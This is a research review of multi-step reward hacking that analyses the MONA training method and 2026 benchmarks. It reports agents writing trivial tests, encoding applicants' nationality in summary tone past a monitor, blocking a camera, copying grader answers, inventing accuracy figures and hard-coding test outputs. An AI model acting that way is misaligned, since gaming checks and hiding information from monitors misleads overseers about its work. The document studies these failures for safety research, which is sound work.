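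Even this comparison can mislead in both directions, because loopholes are unlikely to be spread evenly across environments. If one environment in ten offers a 3 percent chance of an exploit at each step and the rest offer none, the average is still 0.3 percent per step, but only about 8 percent of 50-step attempts would include an exploit. A measured rate of 14 percent would match the simple formula, which assumes an even spread, but would be well above the correct baseline. The short and long tasks therefore need to come from the same environments.

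Longer tasks are usually harder, and an agent that can't finish the work honestly has more to gain from cheating. So p may rise with length even if every exploit takes one step, and a rate above the baseline might reflect difficulty instead of exploits that combine several steps. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing short and long tasks that the agent completes honestly about equally often.

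### Exploits made of combinations

The case for a distinct risk rests on exploits that no single step can achieve alone. The number of possible combinations of steps grows much faster than the number of steps. A trajectory with 10 steps contains 45 pairs and 120 triples, while one with 50 steps contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Five times as many steps therefore produce about 27 times as many pairs and 163 times as many triples.

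Suppose, again as an illustration, that each pair has an independent 0.01 percent chance of forming an exploit:

| Steps | At least one single-step exploit (0.3% per step) | Pairs | At least one two-step exploit (0.01% per pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 45 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 14% | 1,225 | 12% |
| 200 | 45% | 19,900 | 86% |

In short tasks the two-step exploits hardly matter, but by 200 steps they are more common than single-step ones. If real exploits behaved like this, evidence from short tasks would badly understate the risk in long ones. But almost all pairs of real actions are unrelated, and nobody knows the true chance that a pair forms an exploit or whether that chance stays constant as tasks get longer.

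Combinations of steps are also harder to list in advance than single steps. In a trajectory of 50 steps, a team with time to consider 1,000 possibilities could check every step individually, but only about 80 percent of the pairs or 5 percent of the triples. This is a crude model of how people look for loopholes, since a good engineer would start with the files the verifier reads instead of going through all the pairs. But it explains why the two positions make different predictions about how many exploits a team could list before training starts.

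The same arithmetic supports the other side on the question of repairs. Blocking one of the 50 steps removes 2 percent of the single steps, 4 percent of the pairs and 6 percent of the triples. Blocking half of the steps removes 50, 76 and 88 percent, respectively. So repairs that block steps without regard to any particular exploit should reduce long exploits more than short ones. But developers aim many repairs at exploits they already know about. If those are mostly short, long exploits could survive in greater numbers.

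An agent also has to find a combination before training can reinforce it. *h1* (2025), a paper on teaching language models to reason over longer tasks, explains that training directly on long tasks with outcome rewards often fails because very few attempts earn any reward. The same should apply to exploits. If an agent takes each necessary step by chance 5 percent of the time, it will find a two-step exploit about once in 400 attempts and a five-step exploit about once in 3.2 million.

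In a simplified mathematical model, *h1* shows that training on gradually longer tasks keeps the amount of training needed from growing exponentially, because success at one length makes success at the next more likely. A model could learn an exploit in the same way if the exploit earns some reward when half complete. The constant function in the postage example earns 0.02 before the agent changes the tolerance, which gives training something to reinforce. A capable model might also work out the whole exploit by reasoning, in which case it doesn't have to stumble on each step independently, and the low probability of doing so no longer applies. Exploits with many necessary steps may therefore be rare in weak models and become common quite quickly in stronger ones, which is a reason to measure the trend directly.

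### Tracing a reward to its steps

Farquhar and colleagues expect that people will often be unable to tell where a long exploit went wrong. Learning theory offers a partial check on this through work on how much harder it is to learn from one score per trajectory (outcome supervision) than from one score per step (process supervision). Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the difference can be fairly small.

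Their method takes recorded trajectories with total rewards, and finds the step rewards whose sums best fit the totals. With high probability, the resulting error in the estimated return of any policy is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of trajectories, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C, the coverage term, measures how much more often the policy visits any particular situation and action than the recorded data does. If the other quantities stay fixed, going from 10 steps to 50 requires 125 times as much data to keep the same guarantee. That increase is large, but far smaller than exponential growth would produce.

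Total rewards can reveal how much each step contributes. Suppose an agent chooses A or B, arrives at the same place either way, and then chooses C or D. The totals are 5 for A then C, 3 for A then D, 4 for B then C, and 2 for B then D. A is therefore worth 1 more than B, and C is worth 2 more than D. Jia and colleagues extend this idea to long trajectories. Errors in the estimated step rewards could cancel out along one trajectory, but they can't keep cancelling across many trajectories that pass through the same situations with different beginnings and endings.

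The theorem assumes that one fixed policy produced the trajectories independently, that the true step rewards are among the candidates, that each total equals the sum of the true step rewards, and that C is not too large. The last condition is a problem for language models, which usually act on the full transcript so far. Choosing the same action after A and after B then counts as two different situations, and the comparison above no longer works. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing one common training method, that when each state contains the whole text so far, coverage of single steps reduces to coverage of whole trajectories. In that case C can grow exponentially with trajectory length.

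More importantly for reward hacking, the theorem assumes that the recorded totals come from the true reward. If they come from a faulty verifier, the method recovers the faulty verifier's rewards. For the postage agent, it would show that submitting the constant function earns a reward of 1.00 when the tolerance is 1,000. This locates the reward at step 9, but doesn't show that step 3 made it possible or that the developer would object to either step. The theorem is some evidence against the claim that outcome rewards make attribution hopeless in principle, but very little evidence that people can trace real exploits.

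A later thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), considers chains of reasoning with one hidden faulty step. It derives that process supervision needs about 6.7 times fewer examples for a chain of 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100, so the advantage grows slightly more slowly than the chain's length. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that when step rewards add up to the total, learning from totals adds a factor of H that no method can avoid.

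Ren and Xie also studied tasks that give a reward only if every step succeeds. A learner with only recorded outcomes may need far more data for these tasks, on the order of 2^H trajectories for H steps, which is about a thousand for 10 steps and a quadrillion for 50. The learner can't tell from a score of zero which step failed, just as someone trying a combination lock can't tell which digit is wrong. An exploit with many steps, all of them necessary, has the same structure, so this result is the best formal support for the idea that such exploits are harder to trace.

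How hard attribution is depends on the structure of the reward as well as the length of the task, so a two-step task can be intractable even when a fifty-step task is feasible. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that collect their own data as they learn. It shows that outcome rewards are almost as efficient as step rewards when coverage is good. But it also constructs two-step tasks in which the number of attempts needed to learn from outcome rewards grows exponentially with the dimension of the reward function, while learning from step rewards remains manageable.

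An investigator who has caught an agent exploiting a reward has an advantage over a learner with a fixed set of records, because the investigator can experiment. Rerunning a 50-step exploit 50 times, with a different step removed each time, shows which steps were necessary. This can fail if the agent had two ways to achieve the same thing, because removing either one changes nothing. Testing every pair of steps would take 1,225 reruns. The method also requires an environment that can be reset, which rules out most live systems.

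Investigators can also use reruns to score individual steps. Jia and colleagues prove that an action's advantage, which is how much it improves on the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation, can serve as a step reward. If the postage agent's expected final reward rises from 0.10 to 0.80 when it edits the settings file, the edit has an advantage of 0.70, which may help an investigator identify it as the decisive step. But training on these step rewards leads to the same best policy as training on the outcome, so if the outcome measure is bad, it would teach the same exploit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also describes process rewards as "easier to hack if mis-specified".

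### Six tests

Testing is needed to find out whether real exploits combine steps, survive repairs and resist tracing, and the two positions lead to different predictions. For some tests, what the result means depends largely on the comparison chosen.

Reviewers will almost certainly locate the decisive steps less accurately as trajectories get longer, because there are more steps to choose from. In a 50-step trajectory, a random guess finds a single decisive step 2 percent of the time and a decisive pair less than 0.1 percent of the time. Reviewers also struggle to find honest mistakes in long logs, so the useful comparison is between exploits and honest mistakes in trajectories of the same length.

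Shortening the optimization horizon is the most direct intervention, if the task and rewards stay the same. Both sides should expect it to reduce multi-step hacks, since Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. They disagree about how much it would also reduce honest work that depends on long-term planning. If that work declines just as much, or if a simple repair removes the same hacks, the result gives developers little reason to treat multi-step hacks separately.

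How reward hacking changes as models become more capable matters most for the long-term argument. Wang and colleagues propose that reward hacking results from reducing complex human aims to simple scores, and that stronger models progress from flattering or padding their answers to manipulating judges, tests and tools. Their hypothesis is about the kind of exploit, not the number of steps, since a stronger model could still tamper with a test in one step. Finding no trend in today's models wouldn't rule out a later change either. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while, before the true reward suddenly collapsed and the proxy kept rising.

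The results after hardening, and the share of exploits that a team can list beforehand, bear most directly on whether repairs are enough.

| Test | Prediction if multi-step hacks are a distinct risk | Prediction if they are ordinary specification gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Hack rate against task length | Rises faster than 1 − (1 − p)^H, with p measured on short tasks of similar difficulty in the same environments | Follows that curve or stays below it |
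| Hacks that remain after hardening, by length | Long hacks decline less than short ones and make up most of the remainder | Long hacks decline at least as much as short ones |
| Share of exploits listed in advance | Falls steeply as exploits need more steps | Depends on the effort put into the list, and hardly on length |
| Accuracy in locating the decisive steps | Lower than for honest mistakes in trajectories of the same length | About the same as for honest mistakes |
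| Shorter optimization horizon, with task and rewards fixed | Multi-step hacks largely disappear while single-step hacks and most honest performance remain, and repairs can't match this | Honest long-term work declines along with the hacks, and repairs remove the same hacks at lower cost |
| Trend as models grow more capable | Multi-step hacks make up a growing share, and repairs catch fewer of them | The share stays stable, or falls as better models help developers find and close loopholes |

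## Training experiments that change how far ahead the agent is optimized

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether a shorter optimization horizon removes multi-step hacks, using MONA, a training method they presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They built three small environments in which an agent can prepare a cheat in one step and profit from it later. In the two that use language models, MONA used the same rewards as ordinary training and differed only in not counting later rewards towards earlier actions. Ordinary training produced multi-step hacks in all three environments, and MONA didn't. This is good evidence that credit for later rewards causes such hacks, but weaker evidence that they need their own remedy.

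### How MONA changes the objective

Ordinary training favours the action with the highest expected return from that point on, while purely myopic training counts only the immediate reward. Myopic training therefore removes the reward for setting up a hack, but also for useful preparation. In the postage example, an agent that read the carrier's price rules before writing any code would get no reward for reading them.

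MONA makes up for this by adding the overseer's forecast, called approval, so that training favours the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + approval

The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model. The judgement can take a long time, but it must be made without waiting to see how the action turns out.

If the overseer of the postage agent gives 0.6 for reading the price rules and 0.1 for raising the tolerance, training favours reading the rules. The reward of 1.00 that a high tolerance would bring at step 9 doesn't affect training. But if the overseer finds the agent's note about rounding differences convincing and gives 0.7 for raising the tolerance, training reinforces the first step of the hack.

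To train a neural network this way, Farquhar and colleagues let the agent finish whole attempts as usual, then cut each record into separate steps before updating the weights. Each action then has its own multiplier instead of sharing the total reward R:

r₁·∇log π(a₁) + r₂·∇log π(a₂) + … + r_H·∇log π(a_H)

where each r is now the immediate reward plus the approval for that step.

Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper describes how MONA changes the agent's incentives. It uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to a reward that the objective counts. In ordinary training, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later one. The objective counts all the rewards along the way, so the agent has an incentive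 to control all the later states and rewards. Under MONA, the action still affects later states, but the objective counts only the immediate reward and the approval, so the agent has no incentive to control anything beyond the immediate result of its action.

The proof is only a few lines long because the result follows almost directly from which rewards the objective includes. The theorem shows which behavior training rewards, but it doesn't show how a trained model will behave.

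Another theorem shows that MONA finds the policy that earns the most reward if the approval is ideal, meaning that it equals the future reward that this policy would collect. If the reward is faulty, that policy may be a hack, and the agent would learn it from ideal approval. MONA's protection therefore depends on an overseer whose forecasts leave out the undesired ways of earning reward.

### Writing tests and then code

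In the test-driven development experiment, an agent reads a short Python problem, writes ten tests, and then writes code to pass them. Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 649 problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but was not told to consider how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the fraction of the agent's tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

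The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code score, so ordinary training favored easy tests. Suppose that easier tests lower the test score by 0.3 and raise the share of tests passed by 0.3. The agent loses 0.03 on the first step and gains 0.30 on the second. Ordinary training credits both amounts to the tests, while MONA credits them with only the loss.

After about 500 training steps, ordinarily trained agents were hacking heavily. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, one agent wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both input and expected output, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later in training, the agents settled on writing ten copies of one test and a function that returned a constant. MONA agents earned less measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that neither kind of agent had seen. These results held across ten random seeds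 for each method.

MONA removed the reason to write trivial tests without giving agents a reason to write good ones. Under the written scoring instructions, ten copies of one correct test should get full marks. Lindner told Filan that the scoring model probably had some bias towards more comprehensive tests, and that this was probably the main reason MONA agents didn't write trivial ones. He considers this realistic, since a person would also find ten identical tests odd. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so the experiment doesn't show what MONA agents would do if the overseer saw no difference between honest work and the first step of a hack.

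The length penalty discourages one hack but can encourage another. Lindner said it was meant to stop agents from hard-coding an answer for every test, the single-step hack that MONA does not prevent. Hard-coding ten different answers takes a lot of code, so the penalty reduces the reward for doing it. But at 0.002 per character, the penalty also makes the reward for returning a list unchanged 0.016 higher than for sorting it, which further encourages the agent to write tests that an unsorted answer can pass.

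The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers gave training something to improve by telling the model in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They believe the prompt subtly affected what the model tried. The prompt doesn't seem to explain the hacking, because they report that ordinary training also leads to the hack without it. MONA still avoids the hack without the prompt, but doesn't teach the model anything new.

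### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

In the loan experiment, the agent first summarises a loan application. It then sees only its own summary and decides whether to accept or reject the application. A monitor, another fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, penalises any summary that mentions or alludes to nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that knowing an applicant's nationality would increase the agent's reward. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30 percent of the labels at random. They made every applicant with an accept label Welsh and every applicant with a reject label English. An agent that uses only income and expenses matches the label 70 percent of the time. The reward is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, so this agent can average at most 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. An agent that knows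 the nationality can average 1.00.

Over five random seeds, MONA agents scored about 0.40, while agents under ordinary training scored higher than is possible without using the applicant's nationality. Neither kind set off the monitor, whose penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. To check whether nationality explained the higher scores, the researchers changed it on each application and kept everything else the same, including the label. The reward of agents under ordinary training fell sharply, while that of MONA agents stayed about the same.

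The agents conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agents described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio when the application listed her as Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when it listed her as English.

Of the three hacks, this one best fits the claim that multi-step hacks escape notice. A reader could read any one of these summaries and find nothing wrong. The researchers exposed the hack by comparing pairs of applications, which they could do because they knew what to change.

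The researchers advise developers who use a monitor's scores as a reward not to train over the full horizon unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning. But the monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned reward for using nationality in the summary. The agent still left nationality out of the text and encoded it in the tone. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

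Filan asked why MONA agents didn't learn to pick up accidental traces of nationality in their own summaries, since doing so would increase their reward for the second step. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak or the model not good enough at decoding. He added that a single bit, such as Welsh or English, is much more likely to leak by accident than a complex message. With stronger training, MONA agents might therefore have used nationality too, without any plan connecting the two steps.

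### Blocking a camera

Both language-model experiments last only two steps, so Farquhar and colleagues studied longer horizons in Camera Dropbox, a puzzle on a 4×4 grid. The grid contains two boxes, a hole, and a camera pointed at the hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, but the agent earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for every step. An episode ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole, or after 50 steps. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera's view with one box, pushing the other into the hole undetected, and then pushing in the blocking box for a second point.

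Suppose the intended plan takes 8 steps and the exploit takes 20. Ordinary training compares

- intended plan: 1 − 8 × 0.01 = 0.92
- exploit: 2 − 20 × 0.01 = 1.80

and favours the exploit. Other step counts would give the same ranking. An exploit that used all 50 steps would still return 1.50, while the intended plan can't return more than 0.99. By the designers' own scoring, which the agent never sees, the second box counts as −1, so the exploit is worth 0 before step costs and the intended plan is worth 1.

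The researchers computed a policy that solves the puzzle as intended, and set the approval for each action to the reward this policy could still expect afterwards. With 8 steps to go, a move in the right direction incurs a 0.01 penalty and earns an approval of 0.93, for a total of 0.92. A push towards the camera might leave the intended policy with 9 steps to go. The push would then incur the same penalty but earn an approval of 0.91, for a total of 0.90, so MONA favours the move in the right direction. The approval doesn't include the second point because the intended policy would never go on to collect it.

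The researchers then varied the optimization horizon, using a scheme they call M-step myopia. Each action gets credit for rewards up to M steps ahead and for the overseer's approval of the position the agent has reached by then, but for nothing later. They tried values of M from 1, which is MONA, to 50, which is ordinary training. With accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended at M = 1. As M grew, it began to block the camera, at first only when it started in positions where the exploit took few steps, and eventually from every starting position.

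They also added random noise to the approval, to imitate an overseer who makes mistakes. With a very noisy overseer, an agent with a short horizon often failed at the task, and a longer horizon compensated for the noise. Lindner told Filan that a fairly wide range of horizons, something like 5 to 15 steps, still produced the intended behaviour. Random noise is a mild test, as he acknowledged, because an overseer with a consistent bias might keep approving the steps that lead to a hack.

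The range of safe horizons depends on the hack. In a version with four boxes, the researchers varied how many boxes the agent needed to block the camera. The more it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the agent started to hack, so the hacks that took the most steps were the easiest to prevent by limiting the horizon. A developer who doesn't know what hacks are possible can't tell which horizon is safe, and the researchers say that in practice choosing one would require a conservative estimate.

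A longer horizon does not always lead to higher reward. Suppose an agent must choose between a path with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and a path with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and gets a total of 91. One that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and gets −91. Farquhar and colleagues use an example like this to explain why they can't prove that an M-step horizon rules out every hack longer than M steps. The set-up for a long hack may happen to earn reward early, in which case training reinforces it anyway.

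### A hack that began with little coordination

A two-step hack may depend almost entirely on one of its steps. To measure this for the loan hack, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, with no training on the task, make the decisions from the agents' summaries. They then calculated how far its reward fell below the agent's, as a percentage of the agent's reward. For example, if the agent earns 0.80 and the frozen model earns 0.72, the result is 10 percent, so the agent's own skill at deciding adds little. If the frozen model earns only 0.40, the result is 50 percent.

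Early in ordinary training the figure was low. The agents had learned to slant their summaries so that even an untrained reader would make the profitable decision, which the researchers call a single-step hack. Later the figure rose to about the same level as MONA's, roughly 50 percent. The agents had become better at reading their own signals, and the frozen model had become worse at it. (MONA agents have a high figure for an innocent reason. They write neutral summaries and learn to make good decisions from them.)

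This result complicates the distinction, because MONA doesn't reward the early hack either. Slanting the summary earns reward only at the decision one step later, and MONA doesn't credit that reward to the summary. So a shorter horizon works against hacks whose reward comes late, whether or not their steps need coordinating. If agents tend to reach coordinated hacks by way of cruder ones, a developer who catches the crude version may never face the coordinated one. One small experiment can't show how common this progression is.

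### Approval that depends on outcomes

Forecasting the value of each step takes a lot of work, so a developer might prefer to try the step and observe the result. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment. After each summary, a frozen model made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. The optimization horizon was still a single step, but the hack returned. Agents quickly learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, which influenced the frozen model's decisions.

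So the horizon setting alone doesn't prevent the hack. The scores for earlier steps also must not reflect the outcome, directly or indirectly. This rules out several published methods that automatically derive step-level scores from outcomes.

The researchers rank ways of constructing approval by expected safety. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. This is also the most restrictive, because the overseer must be able to carry out the whole plan. A less restrictive way, which the researchers expect will often be the right choice, is to predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. Having the overseer finish the task in a simulator and score the result is riskier, and letting the agent finish it there is riskier still. If the overseer waits for the real outcome, MONA becomes ordinary training.

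### A reproduction with a learned overseer

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, by the independent researcher Nathan Heath, studies approval that comes from a trained model instead of an exact calculation. Heath first confirmed the original contrast between ordinary training and MONA for neural-network agents, using data that Google DeepMind had released rather than a full new training run. He then used simple classifiers to provide the approval.

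| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The 0.0 percent for learned approval is weak evidence of safety. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that can hardly do the task has little chance to hack it. Heath points this out and adds that most of the new results come from a single random seed.

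The learned overseer also relied on prior knowledge of the hack, which MONA isn't supposed to need. Its approval was the estimated probability of intended behaviour minus the estimated probability of hacking, so somebody had to identify the hack before training the classifiers. Heath's experiment doesn't show whether a learned overseer without that knowledge would also prevent the hack.

### Longer conversations and more realistic tasks

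Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations of MONA but hadn't achieved them. When they started, language-model agents were too weak to explore sensible strategies in complex settings. He imagines applying MONA in practice by letting a research agent work for perhaps an hour and then judging whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. He thinks producing the approval would take the most resources.

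Two papers from 2026 train agents over more steps and bear on the argument for MONA, though neither tests it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model against the same automated scorer in two ways, on single replies and on whole conversations with a simulated user. In both cases, the model's performance on a separate evaluation improved at first and then declined while the scorer's marks kept rising. The model also used some of the same tricks in both, such as stacking questions and presenting questions as a set of options.

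These results count against the idea that longer interactions necessarily bring new kinds of hack. However, a conversation's reward was the average score of its replies. Each reply could earn reward by itself, so the model had little incentive to prepare a hack in one reply and benefit from it in a later one.

MONA depends on scores for individual steps, which agents can also hack. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes agents that edit video. When the agents were rewarded only for the outcome, 0.3 percent of attempts reached their limit before the agent delivered a result. Adding a reward for the quality of each step, at a fixed weight, raised this to 44.1 percent. The agents kept calling tools to gather evidence and often never committed to an edit, so the step reward rose while the outcome reward fell. Phasing out the step reward during training reduced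 the problem.

The outcome still counted towards earlier steps, so this wasn't myopic training. But it shows that a developer who relies on step-level scores may be replacing one kind of hack with another. That could still be worthwhile if the new hacks are easier to notice. An agent's failure to deliver a video is easier to notice than a slight slant in a loan summary.

### A separate risk or a weaker optimizer

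Hacks disappear under MONA, but this doesn't by itself show that multi-step hacks are a separate risk. A shorter horizon might just make training less effective, and an agent that learned nothing would also never hack a reward.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that a short training horizon can make an agent plan short-sightedly when there is no hack to prevent. Researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, using only rewards, and compared their behaviour with known planning methods. The transformers behaved most like an optimal far-sighted planner when trained on the outcome, and most like a short-sighted planner when trained on a one-step reward (γ = 0). The one-step reward measured only immediate progress, so this training resembles MONA without the overseer's forecast.

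MONA agents wrote better code than agents under ordinary training, and they judged loans about as well as anyone could without knowing nationality, so the results for MONA itself don't look like a general loss of ability. Farquhar and colleagues also started one Camera Dropbox experiment with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this behaviour about as quickly as it taught the intended behaviour from scratch. So MONA both keeps an agent from discovering the hack and stops rewarding a hack the agent already knows.

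But the tasks suited MONA. The loan summaries had no length limit, so agents could repeat everything relevant. Lindner expects that having to summarize a long application briefly would have hurt performance. In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy that could already solve the puzzle. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task. None of the experiments included good plans that an overseer would fail to appreciate, which is where MONA should hurt performance the most.

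To measure that cost, Filan suggested training a Go program with MONA, using a good amateur player's judgement as the approval, and seeing how far the program surpasses the amateur. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with perfect optimization, MONA does at least as well as the expert whose forecasts it uses, but their theorem doesn't give the size of any improvement. Lindner is optimistic because people can often recognise a good idea they wouldn't have had themselves. His example was reading a student's research proposal.

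The experiments also lack a comparison with other ways of weakening training, such as stopping early, keeping the model close to its starting point, or using a quantilizer, which aims for fairly high reward instead of the maximum. If one of these removed the same hacks with the same loss of honest performance, the benefit would not be specific to shortening the horizon. Lindner told Filan that he saw no clear winner in theory between quantilizers and MONA, and that he would like to see them compared in practice.

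The experiments also don't compare MONA with repairing the environments. In hindsight, each hack has a simple fix. The developer could reject duplicate tests, reward only one box, or remove nationality from the application before the agent reads it. But the researchers designed the environments to allow these hacks, so their own success in repairing them would be little evidence that other developers could do the same. A fairer trial would have a team that knows nothing about the hacks harden the environments, then check which hacks the agent still learns under ordinary training. The team would probably think of the duplicate tests and the blocked camera. If it missed the slanted loan summaries, that would support the case for MONA. But being multi-step wouldn't explain why the team missed that hack and caught the others, since all three take more than one step.

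## Benchmarks that lengthen tasks or close loopholes

The MONA experiments changed how models were trained and kept the tasks small. Five benchmark studies from 2026 instead take already trained models and give them longer tasks, or close loopholes in the tasks to see what the models still exploit. These studies can help show whether hacking rises with task length, which hacks remain after loopholes are closed, and how hacking changes as models improve. They can't show what a shorter optimization horizon would do, because they didn't retrain the models, and none measures how well reviewers locate the decisive steps of an exploit.

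None of the studies systematically counts the steps an exploit needs. They measure task length by the number of tasks in a chain, lines of code or hours of work. An agent can work for a day and then cheat with two commands, so more hacking in longer tasks doesn't mean the hacks themselves take more steps.

### Chains of tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on four kinds of technical work: building a simple predictive model from raw data, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a data set from fragments. Each kind has six tasks in a fixed order. An agent does either a single task or a chain of up to seven, in which later tasks need files from earlier ones. A grader outside the agent's reach recomputes the correct answers, and a set of rules searches the run's log for cheating, so a run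 can count as both correct and exploitative.

Most of the cheats Thaman describes are short. In one task the agent has to find certain request numbers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes an honest agent about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 found an index file that belonged to the grader and copied the answers from it in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions, found that it never opens the trained model, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

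Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks and somewhat more common in chains of up to four. The rate jumped to an average of 8.1 percent at five tasks, then levelled off or fell slightly at six and seven.

The rate jumps and then plateaus, which suggests that something changes at the fifth task. If longer chains only added opportunities, with the same independent chance of an exploit in every task, the rate would climb smoothly. A rate of 8.1 percent over five tasks would mean about 1.7 percent per task, which gives about 3 percent for two tasks and about 11 percent for seven. Exploits that combine several tasks would make the curve steeper as chains grew.

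Thaman's explanation is that agents can check their own work on the first four tasks but not on the fifth, where the grader uses data they never see. Verifiability therefore changes with length, so the benchmark can't separate their effects. A better design would put the hidden check early in some chains and late in others.

The explanation is plausible, but two details don't fit it well. In the tasks on speeding up a program, the grader already runs hidden tests at the third task, yet Thaman reports the same jump at the fifth in all four kinds of work. Thaman also built chains of small exercises, such as comparing version numbers, with no obvious change at the fifth link. These showed the same general trend, averaging 2.3 percent at length five. If that trend includes the jump, hidden checks can't be the whole cause.

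The jump could also be partly noise. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, or 65 across all models, so 8.1 percent is about five chains. Some other figures are hard to reconcile with the sample sizes. For example, Thaman reports a 0.4 percent exploit rate for DeepSeek-V3 on the data tasks, but the design describes about 60 single-task runs of that kind per model, so even one exploit would be 1.7 percent. The paper also describes its sample reasoning traces as verbatim in one place and as synthetic reconstructions in another. The exact figures are therefore less trustworthy than the broad pattern.

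### Harder versions of the same tasks

Thaman also made a harder version of each task, with more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. The median honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23, and every model's exploit rate rose. Comparing the two versions is a better test of the effect of length than the chains are, because the kind of work stays the same.

Suppose each tool call carries a fixed chance of an exploit. A model with an exploit rate of r on the standard tasks should then have a rate of

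1 − (1 − r)^(23/12)

on the harder ones. For six of the models, this gives:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks, predicted | Harder tasks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 7.3% | 8.2% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 21.4% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 24.9% | 22.3% |

The models that hacked most often did so about as much as expected from the extra tool calls, or a little less. Only the models that rarely hacked did so more than expected, and Thaman notes that such increases from near zero aren't individually statistically significant.

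The calculation is rough because the tool-call medians pool all the models. Besides being longer, the harder tasks give agents more reason to cheat and contain more decoy files. The decoys may give agents more ways to cheat, although Thaman says the available exploits stay the same. Both differences should push the observed rates above the prediction. The rates for the frequent hackers didn't exceed it, so this evidence suggests that longer tasks lead to more hacking mainly because they give agents more chances to hack.

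### Larger programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures task length by the size of the program an agent has to write. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to the core of an operating system, with about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests then check the features in combination. For a database, separate visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query.

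Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the share of visible tests a program passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes. A program that passes 98 percent of the visible tests and 60 percent of the hidden ones has a gap of 38 percentage points.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, but the gap grew with the size of the program. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points in tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points in tasks over 25,000 lines.

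The longer tasks also have fewer tests per line of code, which weakens the evidence that length itself makes the problem worse. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, or about ten per thousand lines, while the long ones average 54 for 45,600 lines, or about one per thousand. Sparser testing would widen the gap even if length had no other effect. If that is the cause, the result supports the view that long exploits are ordinary specification gaming, because the fault lies in the tests.

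Zhao and colleagues checked part of this by adding visible tests that combine features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task and barely changed on several others. On the C compiler task it grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy many conflicting tests at once. So better tests sometimes narrow the gap, but they don't help when the agent lacks the ability to satisfy them.

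### Gaming or unfinished work

A gap between an agent's scores on visible and hidden tests can mean that it gamed the visible tests or that it wrote an incomplete program. *SpecBench* contains clear examples of both.

The clearest case of gaming comes from the compiler task. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the recorded output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The postage agent used the same method with a table of ten prices, and the larger version still needed no elaborate plan.

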